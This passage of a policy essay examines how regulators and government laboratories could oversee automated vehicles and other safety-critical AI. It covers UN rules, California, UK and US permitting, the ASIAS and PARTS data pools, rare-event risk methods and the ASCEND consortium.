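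- **Audited safety management.** The company must run a safety management system from development until after deployment, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.
- **Credible tests.** It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show how far the simulation results can be relied on. The authority can demand more tests.
- **A safety case.** It must argue from evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk.
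- **In-service monitoring.** It must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities, and use what it learns to update its hazards.

The draft contained no numerical performance requirements. Its requirement that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision" gave no permitted rate. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of reports from the UN sessions, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

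This is sensible for a product that no fixed set of tests can cover, but the result then depends on who reads the case. Because the 1958 treaty makes approvals valid across borders, a company has a reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest review. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed harmonising the audit provisions, which could reduce the problem.

### When the regulation takes effect

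Press reports disagree about when the regulation would enter into force. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a copy of a UN News report, gave an expected date about a month after the vote. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) likewise gave late July 2026. But François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027.

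The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) supports Guichard. The Secretary-General notified the treaty's parties of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, which began a six-month period for objections. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. Since the vote was unanimous, the regulation will almost certainly enter into force around 30 January 2027.

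China has its own mandatory standard for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

### What the UN rules leave open

Guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft in mid-2026, and an October meeting in Sydney considered a long list of possible corrections. Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions didn't correspond to any requirement, according to documents catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could therefore have no agreed way to check whether a company had met a requirement.

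Japan asked for separate work on end-to-end models, because it can be hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The European Commission proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan might have helped during the San Francisco power cut.

Britain also raised the idea of approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell one system to several manufacturers without repeating the whole assessment. It warned that this could leave legal responsibility unclear and lead companies to withhold information from each other. An assessor might then approve both the system and the vehicle without anyone examining an assumption about how they work together.

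A new workshop will discuss how to apply the rules in practice. Canada, France and Japan chair it, but its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers. Both organisations know the subject well, but testing companies can profit from more checks and carmakers from fewer. The governments in the workshop therefore need enough expertise of their own to judge the advice they get.

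### State permits in California

In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles that require companies to submit detailed safety cases, according to Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, lawyers at Covington. The DMV can approve or deny a permit based on the safety case, and can revoke the permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk. Companies must also test their vehicles over set distances before starting commercial service. The rules allow driverless heavy lorries in the state for the first time.

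A company must also get its permit modified for various operational or technical changes. It matters whether software updates count, because Waymo's school-bus failure began with one. The DMV would be reading almost constantly if it had to review every update, but a similar fault could go unexamined if it reviewed only new vehicles and new areas. A workable rule might require review when a release changes the evidence for a claim about serious injury, though the company would normally decide whether it did.

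### Authorisation in Britain

Britain separates approving a vehicle from permitting it to drive itself. UK Parliament's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* describes type approval as a check against technical, safety and environmental standards. Authorisation is the next step, which assesses whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally without a driver. The Department for Transport plans to use the UN regulation for type approval and to judge vehicles for authorisation against the standard of a careful and competent driver. It will add monitoring of vehicles in use and an independent body to investigate incidents.

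Every authorised vehicle must have a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for keeping it up to standard. According to Mondaq, this company must be of good repute and financial standing. The government can demand information and interviews from the company, and giving false or misleading safety information is a criminal offence. A named individual at the company can also be liable for some of these offences, unless they took due care.

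Cruise's regulators and the FAA both lacked facts that the companies they oversaw had. A better standard would not fix that, but personal liability would give managers who risk prosecution a stronger reason to make sure the regulator gets those facts. The threat could also make staff reluctant to write down their doubts.

The government intends the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, according to *Automated passenger service permits*. Until then, it will run pilot schemes under an older law, which has ministers list the vehicles that can drive themselves safely. The department has yet to consult on the details of authorisation, so it is too early to judge how closely officials will examine a safety case.

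### Exemptions in the United States

American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and none yet covers how well an ADS drives. If a robotaxi has ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, its maker does not need federal approval before putting it on the road.

Zoox did need permission, because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and does not meet several of the standards. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted it the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. The law firm Hunton lists parts of eight standards from which Zoox is exempt:

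- windscreen defrosting;
- windscreen wipers and washers;
- lamps and reflectors;
- rear visibility;
- brakes;
- protection in impacts with the interior;
- window glass;
- crash protection for occupants.

One condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations", which may change and expand as Zoox's driving system matures. This gives the agency a continuing say over Zoox's service that it does not have over Waymo's. It is strange that this oversight depends on the design of the cabin and windscreen, when most of the risk to pedestrians comes from the software. Zoox also still needs permission from the states.

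NHTSA also changed its rules so that vehicles built before an exemption is granted can qualify for it. This saves time, but it could weaken the agency's position, because it is harder to refuse a company that has already built hundreds of vehicles than one that has only a design.

The agency is funding a consortium to gather data for future performance standards. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with planned topics including safety cases and remote assistance, and the public can comment until July 2027. The United States voted for the UN rules, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not write them into law.

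The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in Congress, aims to replace the varying state rules with a federal framework. Companies reasonably complain about having to satisfy many different authorities. But if Congress removed the states' power to refuse permits before creating a federal equivalent, nobody outside the company could stop most driverless vehicles before release.

### How a nuclear regulator is preparing

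Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can withhold permission for work that affects nuclear safety. It was preparing for AI by 2020, when the safety consultancy Adelard reviewed how AI would affect the existing nuclear rules. In 2023, ONR helped fund a trial in which Adelard wrote example safety cases for AI systems to find out which parts were hard to justify. ONR published its AI strategy in 2024 and a joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators later that year.

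*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. The company would first ask what the plant, its operators and its conventional safety equipment do when the AI is wrong. It could then use AI where the rest of the system can tolerate those errors. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning in use, so it mostly assumes training ends before the model enters service. The recommendations are Adelard's and do not represent ONR's official position.

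The approach suits many nuclear uses better than it suits driving. If AI misjudges when a pump needs maintenance, a conventional alarm can still detect the fault. If a robot cleaning up an old site can't interpret its surroundings, it can often stop and wait. A robotaxi on a fast road has less time and fewer safe places to stop.

Other regulators could more easily copy the practice of rehearsing a review. A vehicle regulator, for instance, could have its staff assess a sample safety case before a company submits a real one. It would then learn which specialists it lacks while no company is waiting for a decision.

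### The EU AI Act and products

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs third-party assessment. Medical device manufacturers have to meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight as part of the existing assessment. That assessment is often done by a private body that the manufacturer pays, so the questions about independence apply here too.

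The Act applies indirectly to cars, trains and aircraft. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors, but a robotaxi still reaches the market through vehicle type approval. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires a safety management system and documents showing that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

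The requirements for AI in products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed postponing them to 2 August 2028. The amending law, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to an ERTICO headline. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so manufacturers would have had to meet the requirements before there was an agreed way to show compliance.

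### Does approval buy safety or delay?

The argument against requiring approval before sale is that delay also leads to deaths. The Department for Transport makes a version of this argument against setting a higher standard than the UN's, which it expects would delay deployment and its safety benefits. The argument is sound if the vehicle awaiting approval is much safer than human drivers, but the authority does not know that in advance.

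A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a fleet would replace 100 million miles of human driving a year. At the crash rate of human drivers in Waymo's cities, those miles would involve about 21 serious-injury crashes. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about one, so delaying it for six months would allow about 10 crashes it could have prevented. If the fleet were instead twice as dangerous as human drivers and a recall took six months, releasing it would cause about 11 extra crashes.

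A six-month review that caught every dangerous vehicle would prevent more crashes than it caused only if at least about half of all applicants were dangerous. For a one-month review, the threshold is about one in seven. Approval is therefore much easier to justify if it is quick. The authority could shorten it, for example, by starting to read while the company is still testing.

The calculation overstates how well recall works, because it assumes that somebody notices the danger within six months, which is plausible for injuries but not for rare deaths. It also overstates how well approval works, because no review catches every dangerous vehicle. For example, the FAA approved the 737 MAX before it carried passengers.

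Waymo's failures are mixed evidence for outside review. A reviewer might have found the years-old weakness that let a car drive into floodwater. The school-bus fault arrived in a later update, so requiring approval of the original vehicle would not have prevented it. Requiring approval of every update would also have slowed the repair.

Approval seems most worthwhile before a company first removes the driver and before a large change, such as adding freeways. For ordinary updates, a staged release with close monitoring is probably better, as long as the authority can stop it immediately. The Netherlands has suggested regulating how the company manages data, model development and changes, which would also avoid the need to approve each update. This would be practical, but like the TÜV SÜD audit, it would check the process more than the product.

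### Who will read the safety cases?

An authority's power to refuse is of little use if nobody there can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Checking the cases of ten companies might take only about 16 full-time assessors, each working 1,700 hours a year. Aurora's case for driverless lorries has almost 500 claims, so one reading would take about 2,000 hours if an assessor spent four hours on each claim. If the company also made four updates a year, each affecting a tenth of the claims, checking them would add 800 hours. Ten such companies would need 28,000 hours a year.

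A national government can afford 16 people. Finding them is harder, because they need to understand both machine learning and safety engineering, and the companies they would assess want to hire the same people. The UN discussions suggest that even the necessary qualifications are unclear. GlobalAutoRegs lists as an outstanding issue the qualifications of the authorities and test organisations that judge virtual tests.

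An assessor can also read a claim in four hours but often can't check it in that time. In the crossing example, the company found its mistake only by doing a new count at the roadside. An authority could do such work for only a few claims. If it thoroughly checked a random 50 of 500 claims, and 25 of the 500 were seriously flawed, it would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one flawed claim. If only one of the 500 were flawed, it would have a 90% chance of missing it. A random sample can therefore expose a careless company but will usually miss a single dangerous error in careful work, so assessors should start with the claims that could get someone killed if they were wrong.

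Hiring more assessors would not help much where there is no accepted method. The German train project could not show that its synthetic images were close enough to real ones, and an official reading its safety case would have had no better way to tell whether they were.

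## What government laboratories could contribute

Government laboratories do not license products, but they could help develop a method that regulators could use to check synthetic images. Several already have projects on AI assurance.

### The laboratories

| Body | Usual work | A project on AI assurance |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | Measurement methods and reference standards | Workshops on how to measure the performance of automated vehicles |
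| NPL, Britain | Measurement | A way to assess how weather affects vehicle sensors, with the Met Office |
| LNE, France | Measurement, testing and certification | Joint research on testing AI in automated vehicles, called PRISSMA |
| Oak Ridge, US Department of Energy | Energy, nuclear and computing research | A centre that studies how attackers can make AI systems fail |
| NASA, United States | Space and aviation research | The derivation of a permitted miss rate for "no entry" signs, described earlier |
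| Volpe Center, US Department of Transportation | Transport research for other agencies | A hazard analysis of automated lane centring |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Tests of advanced general-purpose models | Inspect, free software for running such tests |

Some of these bodies are more independent than others. LNE also sells certificates, including one for companies' AI development processes, so it only partly fits the definition. Volpe belongs to the same department as NHTSA and depends on fees from the agencies that commission its work.

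MITRE, a private non-profit company, resembles a government laboratory in that it runs six federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which work for government agencies under long-term contracts. In 2024 it opened an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in Virginia. MeriTalk reports that federal agencies can bring AI systems there for simulated trials, deliberate attacks and tests with human users, and that MITRE planned to admit private companies too. Charles Clancy, a MITRE senior vice president, said the lab could be a blueprint for a national network.

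That network is still a proposal. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) reports that speakers at a summit of more than 20 federal agencies supported it and wanted FFRDCs to play a critical role. But MITRE hosted the summit, wrote the summary and would probably run part of the network, so the report is weak evidence that a network is the best solution.

### Three premises

The argument for giving government laboratories a larger role is that companies underinvest in evidence that everyone could use, and regulators lack the expertise and access to make up for this. On this argument, a laboratory that neither sells nor approves products can fill both gaps.

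Economic theory predicts that companies will underinvest in data that would benefit all of them. Suppose a labelled set of images of pedestrians in heavy rain would cost $10 million and save each of eight companies $2 million. It would be worth $16 million in total, but no company would pay for it alone. There are signs of such a shortfall. According to *North American CAV Performance Data Standard* (2026), a report on a workshop held by two standards bodies, much of the data from connected and automated vehicles is fragmented, inconsistently formatted and hard to reuse.

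Companies do share some information. Waymo, for example, has published its test methods and a large set of recorded drives for researchers. Companies have less reason to share their failures, because doing so can embarrass them and help their rivals. The premise that companies share too little is therefore most convincing for near misses and failed tests, though the size of the shortfall is unclear.

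There is better evidence that regulators lack expertise and access, because government staff say so themselves. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024) lists four challenges for government:

- too little expertise, experience, staff and tools for assessing AI;
- limited access to the techniques and data that companies own;
- no powerful and credible test environment or benchmarks;
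- missing guidance or regulatory requirements.

The list gives no figures, and its authors work on AI assurance, so they may be quicker than others to see a need for it. But other evidence supports the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. Access to company information can be a problem even at a government workshop. When a Waymo safety director gave a keynote at a workshop on vehicle metrics, NIST left the talk's content out of the public summary because it was proprietary.

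The third premise is only partly true. An ordinary federal laboratory has as much trouble offering competitive pay as a regulator does, although an FFRDC can pay more because a private organisation runs it. A laboratory's neutrality can help it gain access, since it cannot refuse a permit or order a recall. But a company that shows its failures to a laboratory will normally want a promise that the regulator won't see them.

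Under such a promise, the laboratory could tell the regulator that most detectors do badly with wheelchairs at dusk, but not that one company's cars have a dangerous fault. A neutral laboratory can therefore supply shared knowledge much more easily than it can help oversee a particular company. For that oversight, the regulator would have to use its own powers to make the company cooperate.

### Reference data and measurement methods

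Measurement institutes are well placed to find out what a test score means in real conditions. In the stop-sign example from Britain's standards body, nobody knew what real visibility the artificial haze scale represented. A laboratory could photograph signs in real fog while instruments measured the visibility, then publish a conversion between the haze scale and visibility that every company could use.

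A laboratory could also measure errors in a test set's labels. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and 2% of the "pedestrians" labelled in the test set are really posts or shadows, which it correctly ignores. The test counts these as misses too, so the apparent miss rate is about 3%. If engineers halve the real miss rate, the apparent rate falls only to about 2.5%, and most of the improvement doesn't show in the test. A reference data set should therefore come with an estimate of its error, as a reference weight does.

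Companies and universities have published many driving data sets, but the transport department still listed standardised benchmarks as a technical challenge in 2024. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess automated driving. The Office of Management and Budget's entry for its planned rule says the eventual tests must be objective, practicable and repeatable.

Repeatable tests are weaker for learned components because a company can train its model on a test it knows in advance. A laboratory could publish the range of speeds, clothing and weather that a test covers, then draw the cases at random and keep them secret. It would have to show that different sets of cases are about equally difficult, or a company could fail through bad luck.

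### Simulators, test sites and trip recorders

In November 2026, ISO published a standard for showing that virtual tests are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard would be easier to apply if companies could compare their simulators against a shared set of real results. A laboratory could stage 60 conflicts on a test track, give companies the starting conditions, and keep the outcomes secret until each company had submitted its simulator's predictions. If a simulator got all 60 right, the rule of three would put its error rate below 5% for conflicts of that kind. The exercise would provide the scenario-by-scenario comparison that Waymo's track check lacks.

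NHTSA (2026) is researching simulation and augmented reality tests, in which a real car on a track responds to virtual objects. It is also developing independent trip recorders for cars and lorries, which could capture events missing from all the companies' own records. In the earlier pedestrian crossing example, the car's log left out everyone the detector had missed. A recorder with its own sensors could reveal those misses if it doesn't use the same detector.

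Test sites already exist, but government support for them has been short-lived. METRO Magazine reported that the US Department of Transportation designated ten proving grounds for automated vehicles in January 2017, from more than 60 applicants. The department stopped recognising them the following year, in *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*.

### Aviation's shared safety data

The best precedent for pooling confidential data is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the US aviation industry started in October 2007. Airlines contribute flight recordings and staff safety reports. MITRE combines these with radar tracks, weather and other data to look for dangers that no single airline could easily find.

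Although MITRE had worked with the FAA for decades, it still had to show airlines that it could protect their data and their anonymity. Only four airlines initially agreed to share data, according to McCollum in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Fifteen years later, 46 airlines were sharing data, covering more than 99% of US airline operations.

One of the first studies examined unnecessary cockpit warnings about high ground, which could have taught pilots to ignore real ones. It led to three safety measures. In 2014, the industry adopted its first measures based entirely on the shared data, without a previous accident or incident, according to the programme's history on the ASIAS website. These measures dealt with aircraft straying from their departure routes. In 2022, after about ten years of work on the problem, ASIAS data helped to bring in an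 angled approach to one of Denver's runways to reduce the risk of collision with aircraft landing on the runway beside it.

It is harder to show that the programme saved lives. MITRE's account mentions an 83% fall in the risk of death on US airlines, but that fall came in the ten years before ASIAS started, under an older safety partnership. US airlines had no major fatal crash from 2009 until January 2025, but aircraft, training and procedures also improved over that period. The evidence shows that the programme found real problems and that people acted on some of them, but it does not show how many accidents this prevented.

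Confidentiality also kept data from people who could have used them. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) that the FAA's own inspectors still had limited access to the data. In a 2021 follow-up, the office reported progress but wanted the programme to get better at predicting, prioritising and communicating risks.

Safety data must also be analysed and acted on in time. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, available data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there, but the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. Nobody had used the data to make the helicopter route safer. FedScoop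 reports that the Army was unaware of some of the risks.

### Pooling data on cars

American carmakers already have a similar scheme, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which MITRE also runs. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes PARTS's second study. Carmakers with about 80% of the US market supplied data on 98 million vehicles, and MITRE linked the data to 21.1 million police crash reports.

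The study found that automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes. The benefit was much smaller for pedestrian braking, the example used in the discussion of hazards. Cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. A single carmaker could easily miss an effect of that size. The carmaker would need about 1,850 such crashes among cars without the system, and an equal amount of driving by cars with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

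PARTS so far covers only driver assistance, though NHTSA hopes it will eventually include automated driving. NHTSA has one vote and every decision needs consensus, so any carmaker can block a study that might embarrass it. Carmakers can compare their own vehicles with the average, but the public can't see which vehicles do badly. These terms probably helped persuade carmakers to join, but they also limit what outsiders can learn.

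ITS America's *Automated Vehicle Policy Framework* (2025) points to the automated-vehicle safety data that NHTSA has collected since 2021 under a standing order. The order requires companies to report crashes, but they do not have to report a car that drives on too early past a school bus and hits nobody. In July 2026, the US transport secretary asked Congress for national data-sharing initiatives, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

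Pooling records of near misses could help small companies a great deal. Suppose that a dangerous situation occurs once per 20 million miles and that ten companies each drive 5 million miles. Encountering it twice might make engineers suspect a pattern. Each company has a 22% chance of encountering it at least once and less than a 3% chance of encountering it at least twice. For the ten companies combined, those chances are 92% and 71%.

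Waymo would gain much less, because in more than 271 million miles it would expect to have met the situation about 14 times by itself. The company with the most useful data therefore has the least reason to join, so a voluntary pool might lack the data that others need. Regulators could make participation a condition of a permit, as long as they accepted limits on using the pooled data to punish companies.

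### Repeating companies' analyses

Outsiders can already check some company claims with public data, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did with Waymo's crash record. A government laboratory would be most useful for checks that need confidential data. For example, the human crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark in San Francisco depends on how much its cars drive on each street. A laboratory with that mileage data could calculate the benchmark in several reasonable ways and publish the range of results without revealing the routes.

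A government laboratory could also rerun a random sample of Waymo's scenario tests, including those in which the software had a collision but the simulated attentive driver did not. Zoox's estimate of total risk would also be worth checking, because outsiders have seen neither the result nor the target. Such work is still hypothetical. Its findings would be out of date after a few software releases, so the laboratory should leave behind a procedure that the company has to repeat and a regulator can spot-check.

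### Rare events

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the risk of accidents that have almost never happened. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that examines incidents at power plants as possible precursors of a serious accident. Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out early analyses for the programme. Analysts estimate how likely each incident was to damage the reactor core, given which safety systems still worked.

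The same method would suit the 24 illegal school-bus passings in Austin, none of which injured anyone. Suppose that analysts judged the chance of hitting a child to be 1 in 1,000 in 23 of these cases and 1 in 20 in the one case where a student was in the road. The expected number of collisions would be 0.023 + 0.05 = 0.073. Across fourteen cities with the same record, about one child would be hit on average, and more than two-thirds of the risk would come from the worst case in each city. These probabilities are invented, and real analysts would have to defend theirs, but the total is more informative than an injury count of zero.

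Physicists who calculated how much radiation gets through a shield developed another technique, called splitting, around 1950. Suppose a simulated car comes within three seconds of a collision in one run in 100, one in 100 of those runs gets within one second, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. The crash rate is then one in a million, so engineers would need about 100 million runs to observe 100 crashes directly. With splitting, they copy the runs that reach each stage and continue the copies from there, so 10,000 runs per stage, or 30,000 in total, produce about 100 crashes.

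Both methods have limits with learned components. Splitting works when danger builds up in stages, but a detector that never registers a pedestrian may give no sign of trouble until the impact. Analysts of nuclear plants can use failure records for pumps and valves, but a retrained network has no such record. The expertise also exists outside government laboratories. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024), for example, has co-authors from a risk-sciences institute at the University of California, Los Angeles.

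### General-purpose models and a national AI laboratory

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test general-purpose models, including some that companies have not yet released. They concentrate on dangerous abilities and security, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A company putting one of these models into a medical device or a train also needs to know how often the model's answers change between runs, whether it declines to answer when it should, and what changed in the latest version.

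A laboratory could measure these properties once for all buyers. It could also test which models tend to make the same mistakes, so that companies can avoid using one of them to check another. Each company would still have to analyse the hazards of its own product.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center for the US Department of Commerce. It would develop ways to measure models, support standards and examine security risks. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. Testing existing models avoids the cost of training new ones, but the laboratory would still need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

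The proposal contains little about cars, trains or aircraft, so such a laboratory would help product safety mainly by improving the measurement of general-purpose models. It would also support the export of American AI, which would weaken its neutrality, and a foreign regulator might reasonably doubt its favourable test results. The laboratory could reduce this doubt by publishing its methods and letting foreign institutes repeat the tests.

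### Training for regulators

The U.S. Department of Transportation has run workshops on AI assurance for its own staff and outside researchers. According to its *AI Assurance in Transportation*, speakers at the two-day event in May 2024 came from NASA, the Defense Department and many universities. The department's transport technology office, the ITS JPO, is preparing resources on AI risk and testing for transport agencies.

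Workshops can teach staff the vocabulary of safety cases, but not how to find a hidden flaw in one with 500 claims. Laboratories could write practice cases with known flaws and measure how many of the flaws trainees find. They could also exchange staff with regulators for a year or two. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such exchanges between its proposed laboratory and the government.

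### The ASCEND consortium

In July 2026, NHTSA announced $5 million over three years for a consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering standards body SAE. The consortium, which NHTSA calls A2SCEND and most reports call ASCEND, will gather data for the first American performance standards for automated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

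The ASCEND consortium will do work that a government laboratory could do, though it is not one itself. Its budget of about $1.7 million a year would pay for perhaps seven full-time researchers at $250,000 each, with nothing left for test tracks or vehicles. By comparison, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the transport department awarded $25 million in March 2026 for research on automated vehicles in rural areas. ASCEND will probably have to rely heavily on its members for data and staff.

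Who joins the consortium therefore matters. Hunton advises companies that the consortium is their opportunity to define standards for NHTSA instead of waiting for the agency to impose them. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports SAE's statement that government and research leaders will also take part, and quotes a truckers' association that wants policies based on rigorous oversight, not "assumptions or unverified assurances from industry".

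Companies have to be involved, because they have the data and know how their systems fail. But if they also choose the tests, they may leave out the ones they expect to fail. NHTSA could pay a laboratory such as Volpe or NIST to propose tests independently and publish the consortium's reasons for rejecting any of them. A small part of the budget would cover that.

### Objections

Laboratories may be too slow. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up, and a robotaxi company could release six versions of its software in that time. This is a good reason not to have a laboratory approve each release, but speed matters less for work that stays useful across many versions, such as a conversion between simulated haze and real visibility.

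Companies can refuse to hand over proprietary systems, and a laboratory has no power to compel them. A laboratory can often test a vehicle without seeing the model's weights or training data, by using recorders, staged scenarios and secret test images. When it needs more access, the regulator can require it as part of a permit or an investigation. Without the regulator's support, laboratories will tend to study the companies with the least to hide, since those are the most likely to cooperate.

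Industry could also capture a laboratory that depends on it for data, money or future jobs. The arrangements for PARTS and ASCEND show that the risk is real, though there is no evidence that either has softened its findings. A laboratory is better protected if it is publicly funded, if it can publish without the companies' consent, and if other laboratories can repeat its work. The last two conditions conflict with the confidentiality that makes companies willing to share data, so a body that runs a confidential data pool probably should not also judge individual companies.

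Private assessors such as TÜV SÜD and Edge Case already examine companies' safety work, so a state laboratory that sold the same service would add little. It could instead test the assessors, for example by giving five of them the same safety case with ten planted flaws and counting how many each one found. If the counts ranged from two to nine, regulators would have a better idea of how far they can rely on a favourable report. Assessors have little reason to organise such a comparison themselves, because any of them might come last.

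Unstable funding is a harder objection to answer. The proving grounds lost their federal status within two years, PARTS depends entirely on the transport department, and the American AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025, with a different emphasis, after a change of government. Interruptions are particularly damaging because a crash record or reference data set becomes more valuable the longer someone maintains it. Long contracts and several funders would help, but a legislature can still cut the budget. More secure funding can also have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists notes concerns about mission creep at existing FFRDCs and about how openly agencies consider alternatives before renewing contracts.

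The remaining danger is false reassurance. A company could advertise that a national laboratory had tested its detector, and customers might conclude that the car is safe. Laboratories can limit this by reporting what they measured, under which conditions and with what uncertainty, and by refusing to give an overall verdict. Officials can also be falsely reassured if they assume that someone is watching the data. US law already requires the transport secretary to respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. A similar rule for serious warnings from a laboratory would require an agency to explain why it had not acted on one, though it would not guarantee a good response.
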